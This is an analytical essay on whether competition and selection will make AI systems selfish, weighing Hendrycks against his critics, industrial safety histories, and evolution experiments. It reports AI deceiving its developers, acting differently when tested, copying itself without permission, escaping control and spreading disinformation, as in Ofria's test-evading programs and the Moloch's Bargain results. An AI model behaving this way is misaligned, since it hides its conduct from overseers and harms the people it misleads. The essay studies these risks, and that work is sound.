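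Hendrycks claims only that natural selection *tends* to produce selfishness, so an exception or two would not refute him. But dogs are an exception because, unlike wolves, they were bred by people, and people also select today's AI systems.

The example is favorable, though, because a breeder can easily see whether a dog bites. Darwin described a less tidy case, unconscious selection, in which people change a breed without planning to by favoring certain animals. He placed it between deliberate breeding and natural selection. AI developers probably do a good deal of this, since they select for what they measure and get other traits along with it. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, found that charging AI agents only for the length of their output also made them much worse at arithmetic. Plant breeders have had worse surprises, including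 potatoes that turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again.

Selection by people can produce harm that nobody wanted, such as a poisonous potato or a careless AI agent. This partly supports Hendrycks's argument, but neither the potato nor the agent has a drive to dominate anyone.

### Whether competition takes the choice away

Hendrycks had anticipated the comparison with breeding in his appendix, where he argues that competition determines what people select for, so a developer who breeds for safety must switch to performance if a rival breeds for it, or lose its influence over what AI becomes. On this view, deliberate selection in a competitive industry amounts to natural selection, because the breeders are also competing to survive.

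Competition limits which traits developers can choose, but that doesn't establish that the traits will be selfish. Dog breeders compete too, and a kennel that sold vicious family pets would lose customers to one that sold gentle pets, so competition would make dogs gentler. Hendrycks therefore needs a further premise, that selfish systems sell better or that buyers can't recognize them.

The premise is more plausible for some kinds of selfishness than for others. A sales agent that defrauds strangers makes money for its owner, who then has a strong reason to keep it and may prefer not to ask about its methods. An agent that disobeys its owner or refuses to shut down causes trouble for the person who decides whether to keep it. Competition among owners is therefore a fairly strong reason to expect AI that harms third parties, but a much weaker reason to expect AI that defies its users, unless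 the defiance is hard to notice or the agent has become too costly to remove.

Boudry and Friederich add that regulation and liability for accidents, not just competition, influence what customers want and which products succeed. They cite aviation and nuclear energy as competitive industries that became safer. They concede that AI differs from both because it has so many uses that regulators may not foresee how it could go wrong, and because even its makers don't understand its inner workings well.

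They don't think either difference makes selection blind. More uses mean more kinds of testing, by people looking for different faults. As for understanding, farmers bred animals for thousands of years without knowing about DNA, because a breeder can see that a dog bites without understanding its genes. This works as long as the animal behaves the same way whether or not the breeder is watching.

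### Systems that know how people choose them

An advanced AI might work out what its developers are looking for and pretend to have it, which a dog cannot do with its breeder. Today's chess programs have a goal only in a thin sense, since they have no idea what they are, how programmers made them or how they affect the world. The researcher Ajeya Cotra calls this understanding "situational awareness". Boudry and Friederich expect companies to build systems that have it, because such systems would be more powerful. Such a system could be selfish in the ordinary sense if it valued its own survival regardless of what its designers wanted. It could also foresee that people would get rid of it if they knew, and hide its motives.

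Boudry and Friederich agree that an AI that hid selfish motives would undermine its own domestication. But they consider the argument circular, since an AI must already be selfish to have such motives.

An invented example shows how far selection could spread hidden cheating once a few systems did it. Developers test 1,000 systems, of which 890 are honest, 100 cheat openly and 10 cheat only when nobody is looking. The tests remove the 100 open cheats, which raises the hidden cheats' share of the population from 1 percent to 1.1 percent. Their share then stops rising, because the honest systems pass the tests too.

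AI systems that hide their cheating become common only if cheating also gets them copied more. If each one leaves 10 percent more copies per round than an honest system does, they make up half the population after about 47 rounds. Developers have about 47 years to notice if a round takes a year, but less than a year if it takes a week.

The circularity charge is therefore right that the first deceptive systems must come from training or design, but it doesn't show that selection is harmless once they exist. Boudry and Friederich also point out that a deceptive AI could cause a catastrophe without any gradual build-up of selfishness. Such a catastrophe wouldn't be Darwinian, which they admit would be "a small consolation" to the victims.

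### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), the biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels warn that AI systems may soon be able to evolve in nearly every respect, including their components and the way they learn. They distinguish *breeder* scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from *ecosystem* scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. These correspond closely to domestication and ferality.

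Eörs Szathmáry is known for the theory of major evolutionary transitions, in which evolution begins to act on a new kind of individual, as when single cells joined to form larger organisms. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight in nearly four billion years. Szathmáry and his colleagues think AI could bring about another, in which it replaces or at least dominates people. They consider the ability to evolve a more important threshold than human-level intelligence. Viruses have no intelligence, yet smallpox is the only human infectious disease that people have eradicated.

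AI could also evolve faster than any virus. According to HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network where Szathmáry works, it will be able to inherit what earlier systems learned and improve itself by design, without waiting for a helpful random mutation. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes three processes. In Darwinian evolution, selection acts on variants that already exist. In Lamarckian evolution, named after a biologist who thought animals pass on traits they acquire during life, later models inherit learned improvements. In agent-directed evolution, the agents decide how much effort to put into searching for improvements. In the last two, a population of AIs could change greatly before selection removed many of them.

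Boudry replied in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, an essay named after the enchanted brooms in Goethe's poem about a sorcerer's apprentice. He quotes the scientists' objections to his work with Friederich and answers them one at a time. Quillette published a magazine version, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, in 2026.

They think the comparison with farm animals is falsely reassuring. Farmers bred animals for the color of their fur or the taste of their milk, which didn't affect whether people could control them. But developers select AI for intelligence, and people control animals largely because people are more intelligent. Boudry replies that programmers have been selecting chess computers for decades, and that the best are now far stronger than any grandmaster but no harder to control. In his view, a desire to dominate has to come either from programmers or from thousands of generations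 of blind selection.

Chess computers show that a system can be capable without having ambitions. They are weaker evidence that capable AI can be controlled, because a chess program can only choose moves. An AI agent may write software, spend money and send messages. Whatever makes it better at those jobs could also make it better at getting around restrictions that interfere with the task its owner set, even if it has no ambitions of its own.

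Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also deny that anyone is in charge of the breeding. Many developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can copy and modify the models. Because so many hobbyists, customers and competitors select for different things, they think AI development looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry answers that farming has always been like that, since thousands of medieval farmers produced crop varieties without a central plan, often unconsciously. He adds that when breeders want different things, the animals should turn out different, which makes it less likely that all AIs will end up selfish. This holds only if the breeders' goals do differ. If most chatbot companies want people to spend more time with their chatbots, thousands of separate decisions will push in the same direction.

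They also object that selection continues after a model leaves the laboratory. A company may train it to be docile, but online platforms then favor versions that hold people's attention or get past filters, and criminals favor versions that are good at attacks. Boudry accepts this but blames the people who choose. Tobacco companies made cigarettes as addictive as they could, and we can explain that without saying that cigarettes evolved to exploit smokers.

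If Boudry is right about this, the evolutionary account adds little to the ordinary one based on incentives. A company that sells an addictive product for profit is responding to incentives, and the remedy is to change them. Spam filters are a harder case for him. Spammers who want to get past a filter can send out a million automatically varied messages, then send more of whatever got through. They don't have to know which features made those messages succeed, and nobody chose those features.

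The two sides classify the Darwin Gödel Machine differently. It keeps an archive of AI agents that write software, and it repeatedly picks one, has a language model produce a modified version and tests the result. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think such methods are "edging closer" to an ecosystem, partly because the agents improve their own ability to produce better agents. Boudry considers it ordinary breeding, because people designed the coding tests that determine which agents have offspring. He describes the selection accurately, but people chose only the tests and might still be surprised by what else the winning agents could do.

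### The letters of July 2026

Boudry condensed his essay into a commentary for PNAS, "Domesticated, not feral". He agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be highly dangerous but thought his opponents overstated how close it was. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) begin *Reply to Boudry* with the precautionary principle, which governments endorsed at a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Under this principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where the damage could be serious or irreversible. They take it to mean that people should prepare for the worst outcome experts consider possible, which here includes the collapse of society.

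Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that caution can also kill people. Opposition to nuclear energy left countries burning more fossil fuel, and he puts the resulting deaths from air pollution in the tens of thousands. During the COVID pandemic, governments suspended a vaccine for fear of blood clots, although the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine. These are fair warnings about precaution as a general principle. But Boudry allows that a stricter rule may be reasonable for catastrophic and irreversible risks, which are the kind his opponents are writing about.

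Müller and colleagues argue that breeding can go wrong even under human control. People will have to judge complicated AIs by their behavior, and no amount of testing will reveal every rare but catastrophic failure. Boudry repeats that breeders have always worked this way. The comparison is weaker here because when a dog attacks someone after years of good behavior, only that dog is involved. If a widely used AI model has a rare flaw, every copy has it, and the same unusual event could trigger it in all of them at once.

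As their most concrete evidence, they cite one experiment in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and another in which language models exploited security flaws to copy themselves without permission. They grant that evolution did not produce this ability, but say it allows a transition to the ecosystem scenario. Boudry doesn't discuss either experiment in *What Does AI Want?*, which is a significant omission because control over reproduction is his own test of domestication.

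Still, an AI would have to do more than copy itself once in an experiment to persist outside human control. Its copies would need to find computers to run on and survive people's attempts to delete them. To evolve, they would also have to vary in ways that later copies inherited.

Much of Boudry's answer is about deception. He traces the apparent lies and threats of current models to their training on human writing. A model placed in a story about a rogue AI will continue the story, just as it will declare its love in a romance. In biology, he argues, deception helps the deceiver survive or reproduce. A moth with misleading patterns on its wings doesn't know it is deceiving anyone, but the genes for the patterns become more common if birds leave it alone. A language model's future spread doesn't depend on how well it deceives.

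This fits badly with his earlier essay, which argued that deception lowers a model's fitness because companies respond by retraining the model and selecting against the behavior in later releases. If getting caught makes a trait less common, then avoiding detection does affect what spreads. Boudry can still say that companies are winning this contest, and he cites evidence that newer models score better on tests of alignment. Müller and colleagues would answer that an AI which deceives people gains leverage over them, whether it learned to do so from selection or from novels.

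The exchange ended with a quarrel over the April paper's question of whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the COVID virus came from a lineage with a very long history of wild evolution in bats and other animals, while AI has no such history. His opponents replied that he had misunderstood, and that they meant scientists had known before the pandemic how new diseases could reach people, and stricter regulation could have limited the danger. Boudry doubts that anyone could have mapped every route beforehand, and expects it to be just as hard to predict which feral AIs will cause trouble.

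### What would be doing the evolving

Individuals are harder to identify in AI evolution than in animal evolution. Boudry draws on an essay by the engineer Eric Drexler, who argues that developers select training procedures, architectures and the numbers inside a model, while whole systems face no pressure to survive. Many AI products are loose combinations of dozens of models that run for one task and then stop, so little in them lasts long enough to have interests of its own.

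Drexler's point counts against the prediction that AIs will defend themselves as animals do. It counts less against Hendrycks's broader claim, because in his account information spreads, and a design can last for years even if each running copy lasts a few seconds. Customers also choose between whole products, as they did with browsers. Drexler's description may also become outdated quickly. One reader told Boudry that the length of tasks agents can handle doubles about every seven months, and expected agents with lasting goals to follow soon.

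*Instrumental succession* rejects biological parallels because organisms and AIs have different histories. Natural selection gave animals intermediate goals, such as finding food and mates, because these served reproduction. AIs are engineered, so people who expect them to want what animals want are projecting. This is a sound objection to anyone who assumes that intelligence comes with a will to survive, but Hendrycks doesn't assume that. He argues that selection will act on AI from now on, and an engineered origin explains only how that process starts, not where many rounds of copying would take it.

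In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey asks whether people and AI could become parts of a single individual. He argues that this would require children to inherit the relationship between their parents and their parents' AI. Human reproduction already makes children resemble their parents. If parents also passed the algorithms on their devices to their children's devices, selection could favor some combinations of person and AI over others. Customs could impose the necessary structure from outside, without either partner deliberately arranging it.

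Rainey developed the idea with the ecologist Michael Hochberg in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025). The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, where Rainey works, compares it to the ancient fusion of two microbes that produced complex cells. The comparison isn't entirely comforting, because one of those microbes became the mitochondria, which supply the cell's energy but can no longer live on their own.

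The idea seems more remote than either breeding or going feral, since a human generation lasts 25 years or more and few people would pass down software that old. But it raises a possibility that the argument about dogs leaves out, that people and AI may come to depend on each other so thoroughly that it is no longer clear who controls whose reproduction.

### If AI goes feral

Boudry and Friederich criticize Hendrycks but agree with him on the central danger, that AIs which copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power and money could evolve into selfish creatures that resist being switched off. They illustrate this with Robotic Park, an imaginary walled jungle in a book by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, where millions of robots fight for control of a factory. The winners get to program the factory to make their offspring. Domingos suggested it as a way for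 an army to breed the ultimate soldier. Boudry and Friederich can't rule out that somebody would try it, or that AIs would escape by accident.

Boudry and Friederich argue that AIs that escaped human control would not necessarily evolve blindly. Very intelligent AIs could plan their own improvements and would have little reason to rely on slow, wasteful trial and error. This may be right, but it offers little reassurance, because Boudry and Friederich also argue that a domesticated animal's character depends on what the breeder wants. If an AI were the breeder, its successors would have whatever traits suited the AI.

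Boudry thinks it plausible that some AIs will eventually go feral, by accident or because someone releases them on purpose. He accepts his opponents' warning that incomplete attempts to destroy them would favor the ones that were hardest to destroy, much as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria. But he expects a long contest rather than a disaster, because programmers have fought computer viruses for decades without either side winning for good, parasites rarely kill off their hosts, and people would have tame AIs to help them hunt the feral ones.

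Boudry admits an exception in a footnote: early humans drove several species of large animals to extinction. The case is awkward for him because those animals lost to a more intelligent species, and people who worry about AI expect humans to end up in the same position. He answers that humans, unlike the mammoths, would have intelligent allies in the tame AIs. His answer depends on those AIs staying tame and remaining at least as capable as the feral ones.

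A reader of the same essay was more hopeful, comparing a feral AI to feral dogs rather than wolves. Feral dogs descend from animals that people bred, and they still wag their tails and are more likely to lick a person than to bite. A feral AI would likewise start out with the habits its developers had given it. How long it kept them would depend on how quickly it produced new generations and whether those habits interfered with copying itself.

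Boudry and his opponents support much the same precautions. He endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, and they want people to keep central and complete control over the reproduction of AI. But a regulator who wanted to enforce this would have to recognize when a system was leaving the breeder's hands. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking five things:

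- whether the system can start new copies of itself;
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in later versions;
- whether it can rewrite or modify them;
- what determines which versions survive, such as test scores, sales or escaping detection;
- what it can reach, for example the internet, rented computers or robots.

They would also require developers to keep records of each system's ancestry, and forbid AIs from renting computers or deploying themselves without supervision. The five checks show whether a system could evolve, but a carefully managed breeding program might meet most of them. The limits on renting and deployment come closer to distinguishing domesticated systems from feral ones, because an AI that must ask people for every computer it runs on still depends on them to reproduce.

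## What earlier technologies show about competition and safety

Both sides of the argument cite earlier technologies. Hendrycks and colleagues point to the Ford Pinto, the Boeing 737 MAX and the Bhopal gas leak as cases in which competition undercut safety. Boudry and Friederich respond by pointing to aviation and nuclear power, which became safer while companies and countries competed.

### The Ford Pinto

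In the 1960s, imported cars took a growing share of the American market. Ford responded by planning to design and build a new small car, the Pinto, in only 25 months. Hendrycks and colleagues write that Ford's president was fond of saying "Safety doesn't sell", and that the Pinto reached customers ahead of schedule with its gas tank near the rear bumper, where it could explode in a collision.

The court record supports much of this. In May 1972, a Pinto stalled on a California freeway and a car hit it from behind. The fire killed the driver and disfigured a 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. The California Court of Appeal's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981) calls the Pinto "a rush project" in which styling came before engineering. Ford wanted a car that weighed no more than 2,000 pounds and cost no more than $2,000. European and Japanese companies preferred to put the tank above the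 rear axle in small cars, but Ford put the Pinto's behind the axle because of its styling, which left 9 or 10 inches to absorb a crash. In Ford's tests, impacts at 21 miles per hour punctured the tank, so the design could not meet the government's proposed 20-mile-per-hour standard.

The court read the evidence in the light most favorable to the victims, as appeal courts do when a defendant challenges a verdict. Accident statistics are more favorable to the Pinto. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977), which made the car notorious, claimed at least 500 burn deaths, while federal investigators counted 27 deaths in rear-end fires. Danley's *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), which relies heavily on research by the law professor Gary Schwartz, reports that the Pinto's overall death rate was below the average for subcompacts, by 8.7 percent in 1975 and 4.7 percent in 1976. Its death rate in rear-end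 fires was about 22 percent above that of comparable cars, but such fires caused only around 1 percent of deaths in small cars.

Competition explains why Ford hurried the Pinto and limited its weight and price. It explains the placement of the fuel tank less well, because Chevrolet's Vega competed with the same imports and passed rear-end tests that the Pinto failed. Schwartz cites documents suggesting that Ford first planned to put the tank above the axle, then moved it because of problems with the hatchback and to standardize production. Ford could have chosen a better design and still had a car to sell.

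But the market gave Ford little reason to make the tank safer. Buyers couldn't tell how it would behave in a crash, and many Americans at the time resented even seat belt rules. Ford changed the car after lawsuits, bad publicity and a federal finding that it was defective. In 1978 it agreed to recall about 1.4 million vehicles and fit parts including a plastic shield between the tank and the bolts that could pierce it.

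### The Boeing 737 MAX

Competition was more clearly to blame for the 737 MAX crashes. Airbus had launched a more fuel-efficient plane, the A320neo, and Boeing hurried to offer an updated 737. The new version had software called MCAS that could push the nose down if a sensor indicated it was too high. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight the following March. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

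Democratic staff of a congressional committee investigated for 18 months. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists the five main factors in their report:

- pressure on production, as Boeing cut costs to compete with Airbus;
- faulty assumptions about design and performance;
- a culture of concealment;
- conflicts of interest among Boeing employees who did certification work for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA);
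- Boeing's influence over how the FAA supervised it.

The pressure on the 737 MAX program was overt. According to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*, senior managers had countdown clocks installed in conference rooms. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) also describes a contract under which Boeing would owe Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training for the new model. Boeing therefore had a reason to present MCAS as a minor change. The contract served the airline's interest in cheap training, but the passengers who took the risk had no part in it.

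Still, the House report blames a series of failures (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*). Airbus was also under pressure from Boeing and did not produce an MCAS. The FAA's weakness matters most here, because a regulator is supposed to stop a company from gaining by haste, and the FAA had left much of the checking to Boeing's own staff. One could even argue that Boeing faced too little competition, since it had only one serious rival in large airliners and an airline that lost confidence in it had few alternatives.

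### Bhopal

In December 1984 a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, leaked methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic gas, over the city. The factory belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. Ayres and Rohatgi (1987), in *Bhopal*, put the early toll at 1,750 to 2,500 deaths. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the gas killed thousands and injured up to half a million. They blame the company for neglecting maintenance and training as its profits fell, and note that people often attribute this neglect to competition.

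Competition was one factor. The Indian pesticide market boomed around 1970 and was crowded by the middle of the decade. Bad weather then hurt farmers between 1980 and 1982, and the company cut back from 1981 until the year of the leak. An inspection found safety defects in 1982. But this was hardly a race, because the managers were saving money on a failing factory rather than hurrying to launch a product before a rival did.

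The choice of chemistry fits the thesis better. According to *Bhopal disaster*, an archived Wikipedia article, other manufacturers, including Bayer, made the same pesticide without methyl isocyanate, at a higher cost. But the cheaper, more dangerous process did not drive out the safer one or keep the factory from losing money.

Governments also failed. *Corporate and Governmental Responsibilities for Preventing Chemical Disasters* lists the national and state governments among the main actors, along with the parent company and its subsidiary, and notes that poorer countries rely on such companies for economic development. A government that relies on them may hesitate to close a factory. The penalties were also small. Union Carbide settled India's civil claims in 1989 for $470 million, less than $1,000 for each of half a million injured people. In 2010 a court convicted seven former employees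 of causing death by negligence, sentenced them to two years in prison and fined them about $2,000 each.

Most of the dead had bought nothing from Union Carbide. They lived near the factory, and their only protection was the law.

None of these three disasters needs an evolutionary explanation. Managers knew they were saving time or money, and in each case we can name the people who made the decisions. The closest parallel to inheritance is the 737, a 1960s airframe that Boeing kept modifying because a new one would have taken longer.

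### Flying

Arnold Barnett, who studies aviation risk at MIT, calculated with a colleague that airline passengers worldwide suffered one death per 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977. Between 2018 and 2022, a period that includes both 737 MAX crashes, the rate was one per 13.7 million, which makes flying nearly 40 times safer.

Boudry and Friederich credit better physics and engineering, national and international regulation, and competition itself. In their account, safety has been the "dominant criterion" by which customers judge airlines, so airlines publish their safety records and investigate every accident. A careless company can fail, and they cite Pan Am, whose security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to expensive settlements and contributed to its bankruptcy.

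Passengers probably consider safety less than this suggests. Most people choose a flight by price and schedule, and assume that any airline allowed to fly is safe enough. Pan Am had already been losing money for years before Lockerbie. Barnett found that the risk per boarding was more than 30 times as high in the group of countries with the worst records as in the safest group. Airlines compete for passengers in both groups, so the difference must come mostly from other factors, such as the quality of supervision and the money available for it.

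US airline deregulation is a better test. Until 1978 the government decided which routes airlines could fly and what they could charge. It then let them compete on routes and fares but kept its safety rules. New airlines and price wars followed. The death rate kept falling, although it should have risen if competition by itself eroded safety. However, the economist Nancy Rose found in 1990 that American airlines with lower profits tended to have more accidents afterward, especially the smaller airlines. Bhopal fits this pattern too, so a shortage of money may endanger safety more than competition alone.

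### Nuclear power

Early critics of nuclear energy made a prediction much like Hendrycks's. They expected companies to compete by building reactors quickly and cheaply, and standards to fall until serious accidents became common. Boudry and Friederich reply that nuclear power is now among the safest sources of energy. In a 2007 *Lancet* paper, Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated that coal power in Europe caused about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, nearly all from air pollution, and nuclear power less than 0.1.

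Those figures compare nuclear power with coal, so they don't show whether reactors became safer. For that, Boudry and Friederich cite the calculated frequency of core damage. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, gives about one accident in a million years of operation for the best existing reactors, and almost one in ten million for new designs. Engineers calculate these rates by adding up the probabilities of the different ways a reactor could fail. In practice, five power reactors have had major meltdowns, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or one in 4,000. Those were old designs, and a single tsunami caused three of the meltdowns, but the gap is still a reason to be careful with calculated rates.

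Nuclear power is also a doubtful example of what competition does. When most of today's reactors were built, their owners were usually state companies or regulated monopolies, which could pass the cost of safety on to customers. After Three Mile Island in 1979, American operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, because they shared a reputation and another accident anywhere could have closed all the plants.

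Boudry and Friederich also mention analysts who think that nuclear rules became excessive and held the industry back, leaving the world with more air pollution and carbon emissions. This is awkward for an argument about races, because the industry became safe partly by building slowly and expensively, which is what a company or country in an AI race fears having to do.

### From Deep Blue to language models

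In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks also draws an example from AI itself, arguing that over the field's history "the fittest models have had fewer and fewer safety properties". IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, searched 200 million moves a second and followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Two decades later, AlphaZero started with only the rules of the game and learned by playing against itself. It was stronger and could also learn Go, but nobody could inspect how it chose its moves. Language models then picked up arithmetic and programming from text without anyone planning it. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users had got it to explain how to build a bomb. Hendrycks remarks that researchers used to talk about "designing" AIs and now talk about "steering" them.

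He blames "the competition to develop the most innovative and impressive models". The trend toward opacity is real, but it has two possible explanations. Competition might select against transparency itself, for example if inspecting a system would expose profitable lawbreaking. Or developers might simply have wanted better performance, and the methods that delivered it happened to be opaque.

The history of chess programs favors the second reading. Volunteers maintain Stockfish, a free chess program that for years evaluated positions using rules people had written. In 2020 the volunteers added a small neural network, which made the program much stronger, and in 2023 they removed the written rules altogether. They had no customers or investors to please. They test each change by playing the new version against the old one and keep the winner. This was certainly selection, but it was selection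 for good chess, and it made the program harder for people to understand.

If the loss of transparency was only a by-product, companies should be willing to adopt a transparent method that works equally well, and research into such methods is worth paying for. If selection acts against transparency, companies would resist even such a method, but Hendrycks offers no evidence of that. The loss also surprised nobody, since researchers knew that neural networks were hard to interpret when they chose them. The unplanned abilities of language models are closer to what an evolutionary account predicts, but they came from training on vast amounts of text and would have appeared even with only one developer.

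Being able to read software also does not make it safe. MCAS was conventional software that Boeing's engineers could read line by line, but it was still unsafe. Deep Blue was harmless mainly because it could only play chess, rather than because people could read its code.

### How far the cases carry over to AI

Both sides picked cases that suited them. Hendrycks and colleagues began with disasters, and anyone who looks for competitive pressure behind a disaster at a private company is likely to find some. Boudry and Friederich began with industries that have good safety records. A fair test would examine many industries to see whether accidents rose when competition increased, as one can for American airlines after 1978.

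The two differences that Boudry and Friederich concede, AI's breadth of use and its opacity, also limit what these cases can show. A nuclear engineer can start with a known failure, such as a loss of coolant, and trace every combination of broken parts that could cause it. Inspectors can guard against the spread of nuclear weapons by watching the few places that enrich uranium or separate plutonium. General-purpose AI has no similarly short list of failures to trace or places to watch. It might help someone make a biological weapon, concentrate power in a few hands, or seize resources for itself, and each of these risks would need different rules.

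In discussing opacity, Boudry and Friederich point to plant breeding, where people still bombard seeds with radiation and see what grows. But a breeder can try a strange new plant in one field, while a company may release an AI model to hundreds of millions of people in a single day.

Even if neither difference makes AI selfish, the narrower claim that competition erodes safety doesn't depend on selfishness. The Pinto had no motives.

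A larger difference is that none of these products acted on its own. Hendrycks writes of a nuclear meltdown that "Radiation may spread, but it's not trying to". A gas tank behaves the same way in a test as on the road, so a fair test shows how it will perform. An AI agent that can tell a test from real use might behave differently in the two, and inspections like those that made flying safe would then be less informative.

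### When competition favored safety

Competition favored safety when an unsafe company could expect to lose by it, and that depended on a few conditions.

Safety depended on somebody being able to recognize the danger. Passengers can't judge whether an airliner is safe, but a crash is impossible to hide, and investigators publish its cause so that every airline can learn from it. The Ford Pinto's fuel-tank weakness caused such a small share of road deaths that it took years of lawsuits and federal statistics to establish, and experts still disagree about how dangerous it was.

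The people at risk also needed some way to penalize the company. Customers can take their business elsewhere, but people living near the Bhopal plant could not, and neither they nor the passengers on the 737 MAX had any say in the contracts. Where the buyers and the victims were different people, safety depended on regulation and liability. NHTSA, the American road safety agency, estimates that car safety technologies, many of them tied to federal standards, saved more than 600,000 lives between 1960 and 2012.

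The regulator had to be independent of the companies, and the FAA was not independent of Boeing when it certified the 737 MAX. The penalty also had to come in time, but the 737 MAX kept flying after the first crash, and Boeing's heaviest losses came only after the second.

By these conditions, competition should be fairly good at correcting AI faults that annoy the paying user at once, such as a chatbot giving obviously wrong answers. It should be bad at stopping an agent that makes money for its owner by cheating strangers, who may never find out. It offers the least protection when the first accident is already a catastrophe. Aviation became safe by learning from thousands of crashes, which was possible because no crash destroyed the industry or killed more than a small fraction of its customers.

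## Experiments in which AI systems compete or evolve

Researchers can make systems compete on a computer, decide what gets copied or rewarded, and repeat the contest with one condition changed. They can't do that with real companies, for example by rerunning the history of Boeing without Airbus. They have run such experiments since about 1990, first with tiny programs that copied themselves and more recently with language models.

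### Programs that copy themselves

The ecologist Tom Ray built a simulated computer called Tierra in the early 1990s. He wrote an 80-instruction program that only copied itself, and let it fill the memory. Random errors altered some of the copies. When space ran out, a routine deleted programs, usually the oldest first. Ray set no goal and gave no scores, so a program's fitness was the number of copies it left.

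Shorter programs soon spread because they took less time to copy. Some had only 45 instructions and could reproduce only by running the copying instructions of a longer program nearby, much as a virus uses a cell. The hosts then evolved resistance to these parasites, and later programs captured the parasites' processing time and used it to copy themselves. Still later, some programs could reproduce only with help from similar neighbors, and others used that help without providing any.

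Tierra was an ecosystem scenario, and its parasites were selfish in Hendrycks's technical sense. They show that selection can produce exploitation that no designer wanted. But Ray's programs had no job and no users who could drop them for being useless or annoying. Researchers who later measured the programs' complexity found no lasting growth, so Tierra is poor evidence that this kind of evolution leads to great ability.

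A later experiment is more relevant to the worry about AI systems that behave well only when tested. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collected 32 stories from researchers whose evolving programs had surprised them. In one, Charles Ofria was studying how self-copying programs cope with frequent mutations, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a program mutated, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

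Copying speeds stayed level for a while, then began to rise. Ofria found that he was giving the programs the same inputs in every test. They had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so they looked harmless in the test and copied quickly outside it. He changed the inputs to match those in the main environment, but speeds still rose. Programs could copy faster by performing certain tasks, and some now performed them at random. A program that performed a task half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test, and afterward about half of its kind copied faster than their ancestors.

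Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent in the main environment and deleting any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors. None of the programs knew it was in a test. Each had a fixed response to its inputs, and the population changed because programs with the wrong response disappeared. Ofria's programs evaded his test without any motives, whereas Boudry and Friederich argue that an AI must already have selfish motives before it would hide them.

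Lehman and his co-authors also describe a 1997 student competition in five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One evolved program won many games by requesting a move extremely far away. Its opponents tried to expand their stored boards to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed. The program had evolved under selection for wins, and crashing the opponent was an easy way to win.

Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions for being surprising, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often such surprises happen. In many of the stories, researchers fixed the problem once they noticed it.

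### Language models that compete for an audience

In the best-known recent experiment on competition, *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to appeal to customers, voters or social media users, with separate training for each audience. The model read a product description, a candidate's biography or a news article and wrote two competing messages about it. Another language model played 20 people with different personalities, who each picked the message they preferred. El and Zou kept the majority's choice and trained the model to write more like it. In a second version, which they call text feedback, they also trained the model to predict what the audience thought of each message.

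They then compared the trained models with the originals on products, candidates and articles that the models had not seen in training. The headline results are:

- a 6.3 percent gain in sales, with 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing;
- a 4.9 percent gain in votes, with 22.3 percent more disinformation and 12.5 percent more populist rhetoric;
- a 7.5 percent gain in engagement, with 188.6 percent more disinformation and 16.3 percent more encouragement of harmful behavior.

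The gains are in percentage points above an even contest. A 6.3 percent gain in sales means simulated customers preferred the trained model's pitch 56.3 percent of the time. The increases in harm are relative to starting rates that were often very low. Except for social media, the headline also pairs results from different models or training methods. The sales gain and the rise in deception come from different training methods. The gain in votes comes from Llama, but the rise in disinformation comes from Qwen.

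The next table lists each gain beside its corresponding harm. All the results are for text feedback. The last two columns give the share of messages that a separate AI judge flagged.

| Task and model | Contests won against the original | Harm | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
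| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Llama's deceptive sales pitches rose from about 23 to about 27 out of 1,024. That increase could easily be noise, because the judge checked the original model's pitches three times and flagged between 1.8 and 2.5 percent of them. Qwen's social media result is much stronger, with disinformation rising from about 17 to 49 posts out of 1,024. Llama, however, became more popular on social media while spreading less disinformation.

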